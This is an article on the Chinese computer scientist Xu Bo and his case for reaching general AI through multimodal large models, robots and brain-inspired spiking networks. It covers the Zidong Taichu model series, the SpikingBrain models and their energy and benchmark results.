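# Xu Bo's talks on the routes to general AI

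## Who Xu Bo is and what record exists of his talks

Xu Bo (徐波) is a Chinese computer scientist who has headed the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state laboratory in Beijing. In conference talks and a 2023 essay with the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, he has treated large models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, as a workable start towards general AI (AGI, 通用人工智能), or AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. He wants to extend these models from text to images, sound and sensor readings, and then to robots. He also wants to take parts of their design from the brain.

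Xu came to the subject from speech recognition. He took his first degree at Zhejiang University and his master's and doctorate at the Institute of Automation, according to *Bo Xu*, a short biography that the University of Science and Technology of China posted, apparently in June 2021. In the late 1990s he worked on Mandarin, in which a syllable's pitch can change its meaning. Engineers of the time often modelled each speech sound together with its two neighbours, a unit they called a triphone. Xu proposed a tonal triphone, which also takes the syllable's tone into account, and a search method that combines acoustic, linguistic and intonation evidence. This work won a best-paper prize at an international conference on Chinese speech processing. He also represented China in C-STAR III, an international programme on spoken translation. Since 2005 his speech technology has been used to monitor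 radio and television broadcasts and to grade spoken language automatically. His background may be one reason the model he presented in 2021 handled speech as well as text and pictures.

The same university biography lists him as president of the institute, director of the university's automation department and vice-president of the Chinese Information Processing Society of China. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023) still called him head of the institute in a notice of 20 June 2023. The institute's home page carried no director's name in April 2025. In September 2025, the state broadcaster's report *我国科研人员研发出类脑脉冲大模型* (Shuai and Chu, 2025) credited a new brain-inspired model to "the team of Li Guoqi and Xu Bo" at the institute and gave Xu no title. It is therefore uncertain whether he was still director in late 2026.

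His name is common in China, and "Bo Xu" in an English-language author list could be any of many people. For the 2025 model, the identification is fairly safe. The broadcaster wrote the name with the same two characters and placed him at the same institute, and *SpikingBrain*, the model's scientific paper by Pan, Feng and colleagues, lists a Bo Xu next to last, just before Guoqi Li.

### The institute

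The Institute of Automation studies both AI and the brain. News items on its home page from the first four months of 2025 include a study of how a macaque's brain controls its hand, an atlas of chimpanzee brain networks, a wearable device for magnetic brain stimulation, a touch-sensitive electronic skin, and a method for aligning multimodal language models with human preferences. The institute also held a strategy seminar on embodied intelligence that winter. In January 2025 the science ministry approved the State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology (2026), which grew out of an older neuroscience laboratory and draws on the Institute of Automation and the academy's institutes in Shenzhen. Its researchers study how brains form concepts, generalise and make flexible decisions, and aim to build AI systems on those principles.

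Outside the laboratory, the institute is best known for Zidong Taichu (紫东太初), a series of multimodal models. Work on it began in 2019, when the institute already had separate models for speech, text and images, according to the researcher Wang Jinqiao in Huanqiu's *中科院自动化所*. The first version came out in July 2021. China Daily (2024) described it as the world's first multimodal model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The newspaper also reported the launch of version 3.0 at a forum in Wuhan. A fourth version followed in autumn 2025. Liu (2025), in *国产大模型紫东太初4.0发布!*, reported that it could find particular passages in a three-hour video and operate a phone app to book a hospital appointment from a spoken request.

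Xu's position gave his opinions an audience that an ordinary professor would not have had. He led a national laboratory with its own large model, which ran on Chinese hardware and software. This matters because China cannot count on buying American chips. Politicians also take an interest in the laboratory. In March 2025 the leaders of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's main political advisory body, made a study visit with their chairman, Wang Huning.

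### Three routes to general AI

Most of what Xu has argued concerns three approaches and how they might fit together.

The large model is the most familiar of them. A neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or parameter. During training, the computer feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. A large model has billions of parameters or more and learns from very large amounts of data. When the data are mainly text, the network is usually trained to predict the next fragment of a passage. A network that does this well enough can also translate, summarise and answer questions, without a separate model for each task. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向*, a survey from the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, wrote that researchers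 had come to regard such models as the core engine of general AI.

A multimodal model applies the method to several kinds of data. In the common design, the network turns images, speech and text into lists of numbers in one shared space, where a picture of a rocket and the word "rocket" are close together. The model can then go from one kind of data to another. Xu's institute calls models "full-modality" if they also take in video, sensor signals and three-dimensional scans.

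Embodied intelligence (具身智能) is the intelligence that a robot or a simulated agent gains by sensing and acting in an environment. City University of Hong Kong's *Embodied Intelligence Forum*, a session organised by a researcher from another of the academy's institutes, defines it in terms of agents with physical bodies that perceive, plan, decide and act on their own. A language model learns from what people have already written, whereas a robot that pushes a cup sees what happens to the cup, so its own actions supply part of its data, including data on cause and effect that nobody thought to write down. But somebody has to collect this experience in the physical world, which is slow. The institute now collects some of it itself. A May 2026 photograph in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026) shows Wang operating a data-collection device at a training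 base for embodied AI in Beijing.

Brain-inspired AI (类脑智能) covers AI whose network structure, learning rules or chips follow the brain. Li Guoqi, who led the 2025 model with Xu, explained the idea to Chen, a *Global Times* reporter, in *首款类脑脉冲大模型“瞬悉1.0”团队科学家接受《环球时报》专访*. Designers on this route draw on the brain's structure and functions to lay out the network. They also imitate nerve cells, which send brief pulses and are otherwise inactive. A network whose units do the same, with a signal that is either 0 or 1, can save a good deal of energy on a chip that works only when a pulse arrives. Li said that an ordinary large model keeps the whole conversation word for word and processes all of it again for each answer, while a brain-inspired model compresses what has gone before and retains the essentials. He hoped this would make responses to very long texts faster.

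These approaches overlap a good deal, so someone who favours one need not reject the others. The model from Li and Xu's team is a large language model with a design partly based on nerve cells, and a robot can use a multimodal model to interpret what its cameras pick up. People disagree about what large models will still lack however much data they get, and about how much of the brain engineers need to copy to supply it.

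### The conferences

Two annual meetings are the obvious places to look for talks by someone in Xu's position. One is the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which began in 2018 and is part trade fair, part scientific congress and increasingly a diplomatic occasion. Chinese laboratories and companies also use it to launch products. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) describes a public conversation at the 2025 conference between Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech in July 2026 to officials, academics and company representatives from more than 100 countries and international organisations, according to *环球时报英文版专访龚克教授* (2026) from CINGAI,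 a Chinese institute for AI strategy.

The Zhongguancun Forum is named after the Beijing technology district where the Institute of Automation has its offices. It covers science and technology in general, and large models were prominent there in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. China Daily's *China accelerating development of large language models* (2023) reports that the model that drew attention at that year's forum came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a separate organisation from Xu's. The model could pick out arbitrary objects in an image from a visual cue.

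### What survives of the talks

Only two of Xu's talks on general AI have a traceable record, and he gave both at product launches. The newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* reported on the 2021 talk, and the news site Huanqiu republished the report as *图片、文字、语音都能理解 这个AI平台是“全能”选手* (2021). MindSpore's *Zidong Taichu 2.0* and a short notice from the academy cover the 2023 talk. The MindSpore article is undated and appears on the website of the Huawei-backed software framework that the model runs on.

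| Date | Event | Subject | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2021 | World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai | Launch of the first Zidong Taichu | Press report with short quotations (Huanqiu) |
| 16 June 2023 | Artificial Intelligence Framework Ecosystem Summit, Shanghai | Launch of Zidong Taichu 2.0 | Supplier's article with two longer quotations (MindSpore); news notice with a photograph and no quotations (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |

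No full transcript or video has been found of either talk, of any talk by Xu at the Zhongguancun Forum, or of any talk by him mainly about embodied intelligence. He may well have given other talks, especially after 2023, so the table may be incomplete.

Xu launched the original Zidong Taichu at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2021. The 2023 launch took place at a smaller Shanghai summit about AI frameworks, the software that engineers use to build and train neural networks. MindSpore gives the summit's proper name, but the academy, in its notice, calls it "an artificial intelligence conference in Shanghai", which a reader could take for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in July that year.

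At that 2021 launch, the institute demonstrated Xiaochu, a virtual character that ran on the new model. Xiaochu produced four lines of verse when asked for a poem about the Tiangong space station, identified a rocket launch in a video, and described an astronaut in a photograph as standing on a robotic arm in a spacesuit. Xu said that the system could understand speech, text and images, and that its computing hardware, models and framework were all developed in China. He stressed that it could produce a sound from an image and an image from a sound, which he presented as a first. The newspaper quotes him directly on the data types and the Chinese components, but paraphrases his claim about sounds and images.

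His remarks on general AI are also reported indirectly. According to the reporter, Xu expected "big data + large models + multimodality" to change a style of research in which each task needed its own model. The reporter also has him saying that multimodal large models would become a common platform for different fields and were an exploration of the path to general AI. Only the slogan is in quotation marks. Elsewhere in the article, the newspaper states in its own voice that many people see multimodal models as a way from narrow AI towards general AI. The article ends with a passage on the strategic value to China of a home-grown platform, but it is unclear whether that argument was Xu's or the reporter's.

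MindSpore's article on the 2023 launch has two longer quotations from Xu, in English translation. In one, Xu explains why factories and hospitals need models that handle more kinds of data. In the other, he mentions general AI, but he wants to explore a path to its "industrialization", which is a narrower matter than how to achieve it. The article's most ambitious sentence describes a plan to reach "self-evolving general AI" by combining Zidong Taichu with brain-inspired AI and with game intelligence (博弈智能), AI that learns to decide by playing against or alongside other agents. MindSpore attributes that plan to the academy, not to Xu, though he probably agreed with it as head of the institute that would carry it out. Like the institute, Huawei's partners had an interest in a flattering account.

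Statements by Wang Jinqiao could also be misattributed to Xu, because Wang runs the Zidong Taichu research centre and has often spoken for the project in the press. He described the plans for version 2.0 before Xu launched it and presented version 4.0 to reporters in 2025. Wang's statements are good evidence of what the institute was building, but weaker evidence of what Xu thought about general AI.

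Xu's commitment to multimodal models is well documented, since he defended it at both launches and reporters quoted some of his words. The evidence that he saw them as a path to general AI is nearly as strong, although it depends on a journalist's paraphrase. The talks contain much less evidence of his views on the brain. His essay with Poo is a better source for those, although it has two authors and was not a talk. The talks contain the least evidence of his views on robots. The 2023 launch included a surgical robot that used the model, which shows an interest in machines that act but is far from a theory of embodied intelligence.

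## His case for large models that see, hear and act

Xu's argument is coherent but spread across several talks and an essay. He argues that large models can do many tasks without a separate design for each. People learn through several senses, so a model meant to match them needs more than text. With enough kinds of data, it can work in factories and hospitals, and if it also controls a robot, it can learn from its surroundings. The points about generality and robots come mainly from the 2023 essay, and those about the senses and industry from the launch talks.

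The rest of Xu's case depends on large models being general. Xu and Poo (2023), in *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence*, wrote that large models "point to a feasible approach for developing AGI". In their view, such models had largely passed the classical Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation, and their abilities were still growing with no known upper limit. Neither reason is conclusive. A machine can converse well and still plan badly, and the growth may have a limit that nobody has found yet. But Xu and Poo called the approach only "feasible", and they spent most of the essay on what large models should borrow from the brain, chiefly to save energy.

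Zhu Yousong, a colleague at the institute's large-model centre, later used Tesla's driving software to illustrate the benefit of generality in his August 2024 slides, *多模态大模型的实践与思考*. One system handles perception, planning and decisions, so engineers no longer write separate rules for speed bumps, stop signs and roundabouts.

Xu argued for multimodal models by analogy with people. According to MindSpore, he said that people need several kinds of input to learn and interact, and that this was why his institute had favoured such models from the start. MindSpore's *From Perception to Cognition*, an account of a talk by Wang Jinqiao six weeks earlier, gives a fuller version of the argument, in which people build their understanding from images, sounds and words together from infancy.

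The analogy with how children learn does not settle what a machine needs. People born blind or deaf still develop general intelligence, so neither sight nor hearing is indispensable. A defender of Xu could reply that these people still touch and move, and that nobody has ever learned from text alone. But a language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, and much of that text describes what people saw and heard.

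### How one model handles pictures, sound and text

At the 2021 launch, Xu said that adding speech had allowed the model to represent all three kinds of data in a unified way. A small example shows what such a shared representation involves. Suppose that the network turns every input into just two numbers, where a real model would use hundreds or thousands. It turns a photograph of a barking dog into (0.8, 0.6), a recording of a bark into (0.6, 0.8) and a recording of a whistling kettle into (−0.6, 0.8). To measure how well two inputs match, the computer multiplies their first numbers, multiplies their second numbers and adds the results:

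- photograph and bark: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- photograph and kettle: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

With lists scaled in this way, the highest possible score is 1. The bark therefore matches the photograph well and the kettle does not.

These numbers are arbitrary before training. One common training method, contrastive learning, mixes many true pairs, such as a picture and its caption, with false ones, and adjusts the network until true pairs score high and false pairs score low. Zidong Taichu's own recipe may differ, but the aim is the same. To turn a picture into a sound, another part of the network, called a decoder, uses the picture's numbers to produce a sound that fits them.

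Text can also link pictures to sounds. A model trained on captioned photographs of dogs and captioned recordings of barking can connect the two, even if it was never given a photograph paired with a bark. Matched sets of picture, sound and text are scarce. Huanqiu reported that the institute's team could train on loosely matched data of all three kinds or any two, which made the data cheaper to collect and clean. The uses Xu proposed in 2021 were modest: dubbing videos, reading out broadcasts, summarising headlines and making posters.

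From a score of 0.96, the computer can learn that dogs and barks go together, but not that the dog makes the noise or what would happen if someone threw a stick. More kinds of data give the model more such associations, but some questions about cause and effect are hard to answer without acting, which is one reason to use a robot.

### The June 2023 launch

Version 2.0 of Zidong Taichu added video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds (sets of points that trace the surfaces of objects). On stage, Xu showed that the model could present Beethoven's story through the *Moonlight Sonata*, find positions in a 3D scene, and analyse a situation from pictures and voices together. MindSpore also lists music generation, signal interpretation and conversation about several kinds of data among the functions demonstrated.

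He justified the additions by what users of the first version had asked for. Factories needed a model that could process temperature, humidity, pressure and liquid levels. Hospitals had examination results in tables alongside images from many different machines. Combining such inputs in one model has a clear benefit. A falling liquid level is normal while a tank is emptying but alarming while its valves are shut, and a system that measures only the level cannot distinguish the two cases. This argument supports the model's usefulness, but a model that could read every gauge in a refinery might still be no closer to general intelligence.

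The largest claim at the launch was that version 2.0 had advanced from perception through cognition to decision. In an operating theatre, that would mean first recognising the tissue and the instrument, then working out that the instrument is too close to a blood vessel, and then advising the surgeon to stop. Xu's example was MicroNeuro, a brain surgery robot in which the model combined visual and tactile data during the operation to help doctors judge the situation. He also cited work with Peking Union Medical College Hospital on diagnosing rare diseases, and uses in legal advice and in reading images of traffic violations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences added that the model could extract the key facts of a legal case within a second.

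Neither account of the launch gives an error rate or compares the model with doctors or lawyers. The wording of the claim is also older than the model. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) trace a plan for a "perception-cognition-decision" chain to May 2021, when the institute, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a joint AI platform. By 2023 the chain had been a goal of the programme for two years, and the demonstrations are weak evidence that the model had achieved it.

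The accounts also differ on the size of version 1.0. MindSpore's English articles give "hundreds of billions" of parameters. The Chinese figure, used in Huanqiu's report on Wang's plans in May 2023, is 千亿, literally 100 billion. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also used "100-billion-parameter" in June 2026. The right figure is therefore about 100 billion, though it is the developers' own and seems closer to an order of magnitude than a count. The version they opened to outside users in May 2023 was much smaller, labelled 3.8B.

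### Chinese chips and an open platform

The model ran on Huawei's Ascend processors and its MindSpore framework, at a computing centre in Wuhan. In the launch talk, Xu said the institute was building an open service platform on top of this to "integrate resources from industry, education, and research". According to MindSpore's account of Wang's talk, nearly 70 organisations had already joined a multimodal AI alliance led by the institute.

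A rough calculation suggests that domestic hardware limited the size of model an institute of this kind could train. Xu and Poo described a large language model as having about 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10²³ in total for such a model. Hannas and colleagues report that the Wuhan centre opened in 2021 with a capacity of 100 petaflops, or 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training the model there would have taken about 70 days at full speed, which real training seldom reaches, and the centre had 270 users by March 2023. Its capacity had quadrupled by September 2024, but the developers still claimed 100 billion parameters for version 3.0. An institute with this much computing power had more reason to seek progress through new kinds of data and new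 designs than through larger models.

Industrial use of the platform may have been part of the research plan as well as a way to pay for it. Xu presented factory data as something customers needed the model to handle. Hannas and colleagues argue that companies in the Wuhan programme also expose the AI to real problems by using it, and that its developers expect this to make it more general. They note that the Zidong Taichu centre's stated goal is an "evolvable" platform for open and complex environments.

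The Academy's plan to combine the model with brain-inspired and game intelligence would take this further. An agent that plays against others produces its own training data and meets harder opponents as it improves, which may be what "self-evolving" meant. Xinhua's *China unveils brain-inspired AI for next-gen efficient computing* (2025) presented the institute's brain-inspired model SpikingBrain, unveiled in September 2025, as a new system in its own right.

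### Robots as a source of learning

The essay is the only source in which Xu makes a general claim about embodiment. He and Poo predicted that language models could contribute to "large embodiment models", which would work with robots and "perceive and learn through interactions with their environments". The press report of his 2021 talk in Shanghai does not mention robots. The surgical robot of 2023 assisted doctors, but the accounts of that launch do not indicate that the model learned from the operations.

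Poo may have supplied part of the forecast. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that "the LLM can serve as the brain of the robot" and that humanoid robots with embodied AI would be the most active field of the next five to ten years. The idea was also close to government policy. In May 2023, two weeks before Xu's launch talk, Beijing's city government had named embodied and brain-like intelligence among the new paths to general AI. On 3 November, the day the essay appeared, the industry ministry called for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large models.

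The forecast combines the idea that a large model, once trained, can run a robot with the idea that running a robot makes the model more intelligent. The first could be true without the second. To support their prediction, Xu and Poo cited *A Generalist Agent*, a 2022 paper by Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, which is mainly relevant to the first idea. The paper describes Gato, a single network trained to play video games, caption images, hold conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned from a fixed collection of data, much of it recordings of other agents at work, rather than by trying things out for itself.

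Hannas and colleagues add two theoretical advantages to the case for the second idea. People's descriptions of the world contain omissions and mistakes, whereas a robot gets feedback when it is wrong. Networked robots can also share what each has learned. In practice, collecting data this way is slow, robots break things, and much of what they record is repetitive.

### Later versions and the robots of 2026

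Xu was right that large models would handle many kinds of data. China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024) reported substantial advances in such models by the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference and cited OpenAI's GPT-4o, which worked with text, voice and images. These advances support the direction he chose more than his reasons for it. OpenAI had begun with text models and added other kinds of data later, so developers did not have to follow the institute in building in several senses from the beginning.

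His institute's own series is harder to judge.

| Version | Launch | Main additions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | July 2021 | Text, images and speech in one model | Huanqiu |
| 2.0 | June 2023 | Video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds | MindSpore |
| 3.0 | November 2024 | Changes to algorithms, data processing and training | China Daily |
| 4.0 | Autumn 2025 | Reasoning about images and long videos; operation of apps, cars and robots | Liu |

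The launch reports contain no independent test scores for any of the four. Version 3.0 won a technology award at the 2024 World Internet Conference, according to China Daily's *'Zidong Taichu' multimodal model 3.0 launched at OVC* (2024), but the award does not measure how well the model performs. These reports therefore don't show whether the institute's early start with multimodal data gave it a better model than its rivals had.

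The series moved towards robots, as one would expect from the essay. Wang told Liu in 2025 that version 4.0 could act in real settings through cars and robots. By mid-2026 his team was focusing on embodied AI and scientific research. Photographs from its Beijing training base show a humanoid repairing electrical equipment under an employee's control.

Others in China had reached a similar view of what robots lacked. Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, said in a report from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) that robot hardware was generally good enough but that the AI fell far short of what industry needed. A year later, robots that worked together on practical tasks were a main attraction at the Shanghai conference, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026* (2026).

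Two results from November 2026 bear more directly on the forecast. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

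The Artificial Analysis test suggests that a general-purpose language model can control a humanoid body, at least in simulation. This fits the idea that a large model can serve as a robot's brain, and it counts against the view that a model must develop in a body before it can use one. But 39 of the 100 episodes failed, and a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real machines.

The Mercedes-Benz trial is weaker evidence on this point, because Google DeepMind makes its Gemini Robotics models specifically for robots. The first, from 2025, was a general Gemini model further trained on robot actions. The two success rates also don't show which approach works better, since the robot did one kind of job on real production lines and the language models were tested on ten different tasks in a simulation.

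Neither result shows that acting in the world makes a model more intelligent in general, which is the more ambitious part of the forecast. Today's strongest general-purpose models became good at mathematics and programming without a body. A fair test would train one copy of a model on robot experience and another copy on an equal amount of video and text, then compare them on problems that involve no robot.

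## His case for learning from the brain

Xu makes his fullest argument for copying the brain in his 2023 essay with Poo in *National Science Review*. They propose reducing the energy that large models use by borrowing from the brain's wiring and its ways of learning and computing.

Poo had made part of this argument years earlier, at a Beijing seminar reported by the CAS Institute of Automation (2017). He said that AI should learn quickly, be versatile and save energy, and he contrasted AI's static structure with a brain that rewires itself over decades. He returned to the theme in a 2025 talk, *脑科学与类脑人工智能*. The research Xu has supervised since the essay shows his commitment more clearly.

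### The energy argument

The human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and runs on roughly 20 watts. Xu and Poo set this against the cost of ChatGPT, for which they relied on outside analysts. Training had cost about $1.7 million in rented computing, and each 1,000 tokens of use cost about 0.177 cents. A company pays for training once, whereas the cost of use grows with every question. At those prices, the two are equal after

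$1,700,000 ÷ $0.00177 × 1,000 ≈ 960 billion tokens.

If 100 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, they would pass that total in under ten days. Xu and Poo also cited an estimate that replacing Google search with ChatGPT would take more than four million Nvidia A100 processors. At up to 400 watts each, these would draw about 1.6 gigawatts.

All of these are 2023 estimates, and the dollar figures measure energy only loosely because much of the money pays for hardware. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google reported a direct measurement of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to the company's Gemini apps. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 43 seconds. So a machine answering a short question does not obviously use more energy than a person who thinks about it for a minute, although long tasks use far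 more than the median prompt.

Comparisons between whole systems look more dramatic. Zhang Xu, the president of the Chinese Neuroscience Society, said in an interview that an AI system "of the same scale" as the brain consumes 8 megawatts, 400,000 times the brain's 20 watts (Ji, 2026, *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户*). But a data centre serves many people at once, and if 400,000 people shared the 8 megawatts, each person's share would be 20 watts. The phrase "the same scale" is also unclear, because an artificial unit is much simpler than a nerve cell.

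The brain proves that general intelligence can run on very little power, but that doesn't tell us whether silicon can do the same by imitating the brain.

### Varied cells and selective wiring

Xu and Poo credit the brain's efficiency to evolution, which supplied its cell types and main connections, and to childhood, when experience refines them. They think engineers can learn from the adult brain without repeating that history, even if no one ever manages to build a "child machine" and educate it, as Alan Turing once suggested doing.

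A typical large model stacks many similar layers, and developers often improve it by adding more layers, units and connections. The brain has many kinds of nerve cells, and each kind connects mainly to certain others. Such selective connections can save a great deal of computation. Two groups of 1,000 units have a million possible connections between them, but only 50,000 if each unit in one group connects to just 50 in the other. It is hard to know which 50 to keep. Xu and Poo hope to find out from maps of gene activity across the whole brain, which identify cell types, and from maps of the connections between those types.

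Learning from the brain has worked before. *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) traces the convolutional network, long the standard design for recognising images, to an earlier model that copied the arrangement of cells in the visual cortex. Xu and Poo also credit brain wiring with inspiring revised versions of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. That claim is weaker, since the transformer itself came out of work on machine translation.

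Xu has also worked on a related idea, making each unit of a network more complex. The South China Morning Post named him among the researchers. His colleague Li Guoqi told CGTN (2024) that the usual method of enlarging networks relies on "external complexity", and that the institute was trying "internal complexity" instead. A network with more complex units might need fewer of them, although each would take more computation.

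### Learning rules that work locally

Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends the output error back through the network to adjust every connection. It works well because each adjustment reflects the connection's effect on the final answer. But it takes a lot of memory and computation, since the computer has to store each layer's activity and then make a second pass through the network. Xu and Poo want to improve or replace it with rules closer to the brain's, in which a connection changes according to nearby activity.

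The best-known such rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Poo helped establish it with Bi Guoqiang in a 1998 study of cultured rat neurons. The connection between two cells strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weakens if it fires just after. The closer the two pulses are in time, the larger the change.

Suppose, for illustration, that a connection has a strength of 0.50 and that the size of the change is 0.05 × e^(−t/20), where t is the gap in milliseconds.

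- The sender fires 10 ms before the receiver: the strength rises by 0.030 to 0.530.
- The sender fires 40 ms before the receiver: it rises by 0.007 to 0.507.
- The sender fires 10 ms after the receiver: it falls by 0.030 to 0.470.

The rule needs only two firing times, so each connection can adjust itself without waiting for an error signal from the far end of the network. But the connection in the first case grows stronger even if the network has just given a wrong answer. Hebbian learning, an older family of rules that strengthen the link between cells that are active together, also takes no account of how a connection affects the output. Chen, Wei and colleagues blame its poor results on this.

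Xu and Poo's partial answer draws on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that act on many connections at once and change how readily they adapt. A program could imitate this by keeping the increase of 0.030 only when its answer earned a reward. This takes little computation but is crude, because the whole network receives one signal, whereas backpropagation calculates a separate correction for each connection. Xu and Poo therefore also suggest merging local rules with conventional training. They cite work by Zhang Tielin, a colleague at the institute, whose staff page lists a dopamine-based learning method for spiking networks and applications in language processing and motion control.

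### Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

The remaining proposal changes the arithmetic the network uses. A unit might have three incoming connections of strength 0.4, −0.1 and 0.7. In an ordinary network, its inputs might be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, so the computer multiplies each input by its connection's strength and adds the results. In a spiking network, each input is either a pulse or silence. If only the first and third inputs send a pulse, the computer adds 0.4 and 0.7 to get 1.1 and ignores the second connection. The unit sends its own pulse if the total passes its threshold.

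This saves energy only on neuromorphic chips, which are driven by pulses. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI, does its arithmetic at a fixed clock rate and gains little from scattered zeros. Neuromorphic chips also keep memory next to the computing units, so moving data takes less energy. Xu and Poo expected this combination to lower the cost of both training and use.

### The SpikingBrain models of 2025

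The main test from Xu's institute is SpikingBrain, released in September 2025. Pan and colleagues say that Xu and Li supervised the project, and they list both as corresponding authors.

The team built a model with 7 billion parameters and another with 76 billion, of which about 12 billion are active for any one token. It converted both from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model from Alibaba, with about 150 billion tokens of further training. Pan and colleagues put this at about 2% of the data that training from scratch would need, but Alibaba had already trained the original on 18 trillion tokens. The project therefore shows that a team can convert an ordinary model into a partly spiking one with relatively little further training, but not that a brain-like network can learn language from so little data.

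The conversion made two main changes. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, half the layers use only the last 4,000 tokens, and the other half compress everything so far into a fixed-size summary, so the work grows only in proportion to the text's length.

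The other change turns the numbers that pass between layers into pulses. The program sets a threshold at a third of the average size of the numbers, divides each number by it and rounds the result. If the average is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, so a value of 1.0 becomes 5 and 0.05 becomes 0. In binary, 5 is 101, so the unit sends a pulse, skips a step and sends another, while a 0 produces no pulse.

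Before the team added the pulses, the smaller model scored as follows.

| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.8 | 74.2 | 65.7 |
| CMMLU (the same in Chinese) | 71.6 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.9 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 43.3 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

The smaller model roughly matched Meta's Llama on general knowledge in English, but scored below the model it was built from on every test. The 76-billion-parameter model came closer to that original, scoring 73.6 against 75.3 on MMLU, but still trailed it on all five reported tests despite having ten times as many parameters. Adding pulses lowered both models' average scores by about 2%. After training as a chatbot, the smaller model scored 42.7 on a test of following instructions, against 73.2 for Qwen.

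The main gain was speed on long texts. With an input of a million tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model produced its first word in about 1 second, while Qwen took 28, a 26.5-fold difference. The better-known figure of more than 100-fold, for four million tokens, is an extrapolation, because the team could not run Qwen at that length. The speed came with poorer recall. In a smaller experiment, Pan and colleagues hid a fact in a text of about 8,000 tokens. A model with ordinary attention found it 98% of the time, while one with SpikingBrain's mixture of attention types found it 44% of the time.

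The team tested each component separately on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With an input of 128,000 tokens, the new attention layers cut the wait for the first word from 12.6 seconds to 4.7. The pulses made no difference to speed, because the GPU simply processed the rounded whole numbers.

The case for the pulses therefore depends on energy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 18.4% of the channels (the individual numbers passed into a layer) sent no pulse. The often-quoted figure of 69% is the share of time slots that were empty, not the share of channels that sent nothing. Channels sent an average of 1.13 pulses each. Pan and colleagues multiplied this by a published figure of 0.03 picojoules for an 8-bit addition to get about 0.034 picojoules per channel. An ordinary multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.23 in 8-bit, so the calculated saving is 97.7%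 against 16-bit and 85.2% against 8-bit.

The 8-bit comparison is fairer, since ordinary models can also run at that precision. But the energy was calculated rather than measured, and the calculation omits the circuits that route the pulses. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that real memory fetches data in blocks, so a chip may have to load the connections of a silent channel along with those of its neighbours.

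The team trained SpikingBrain on hundreds of ordinary GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, not on neuromorphic chips. *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* (Zhao, 2026) puts the number at 512. Xinhua reported that the model was both trained and run entirely on Chinese GPUs, but the 26.5-fold speed-up comes from tests on Nvidia H100s. The training run showed that the Chinese hardware was adequate. It lasted more than two weeks without interruption and used 23.4% of the chips' theoretical capacity, against 25.8% for a comparable Nvidia cluster.

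SpikingBrain partly tests one of the essay's three proposals, the use of pulses, though only in software. The team trained it by backpropagation, so it does not test local learning rules. It also hardly tests varied cell types. The larger model divides some layers into specialised modules, which Pan and colleagues compare to specialised brain circuits, but ordinary models do the same. Li told Zhao that he wanted to turn each unit from a simple point into a "small universe" with complex dynamics of its own. In the published model, the team instead removed even the gradual leak of charge found in standard spiking units, to make training stable.

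### The 2026 successor

Xu is again a corresponding author of the follow-up, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). The team converted Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter model with 14 billion tokens of continued training, less than a tenth of what the earlier SpikingBrain model needed. To improve recall, they restored full attention in one layer and let nine others look up selected passages exactly. With an input of four million tokens, the model produced its first word in 46 seconds, compared with 471 for Qwen3-4B. The team measured this tenfold gain, which is smaller than the hundredfold one claimed in 2025.

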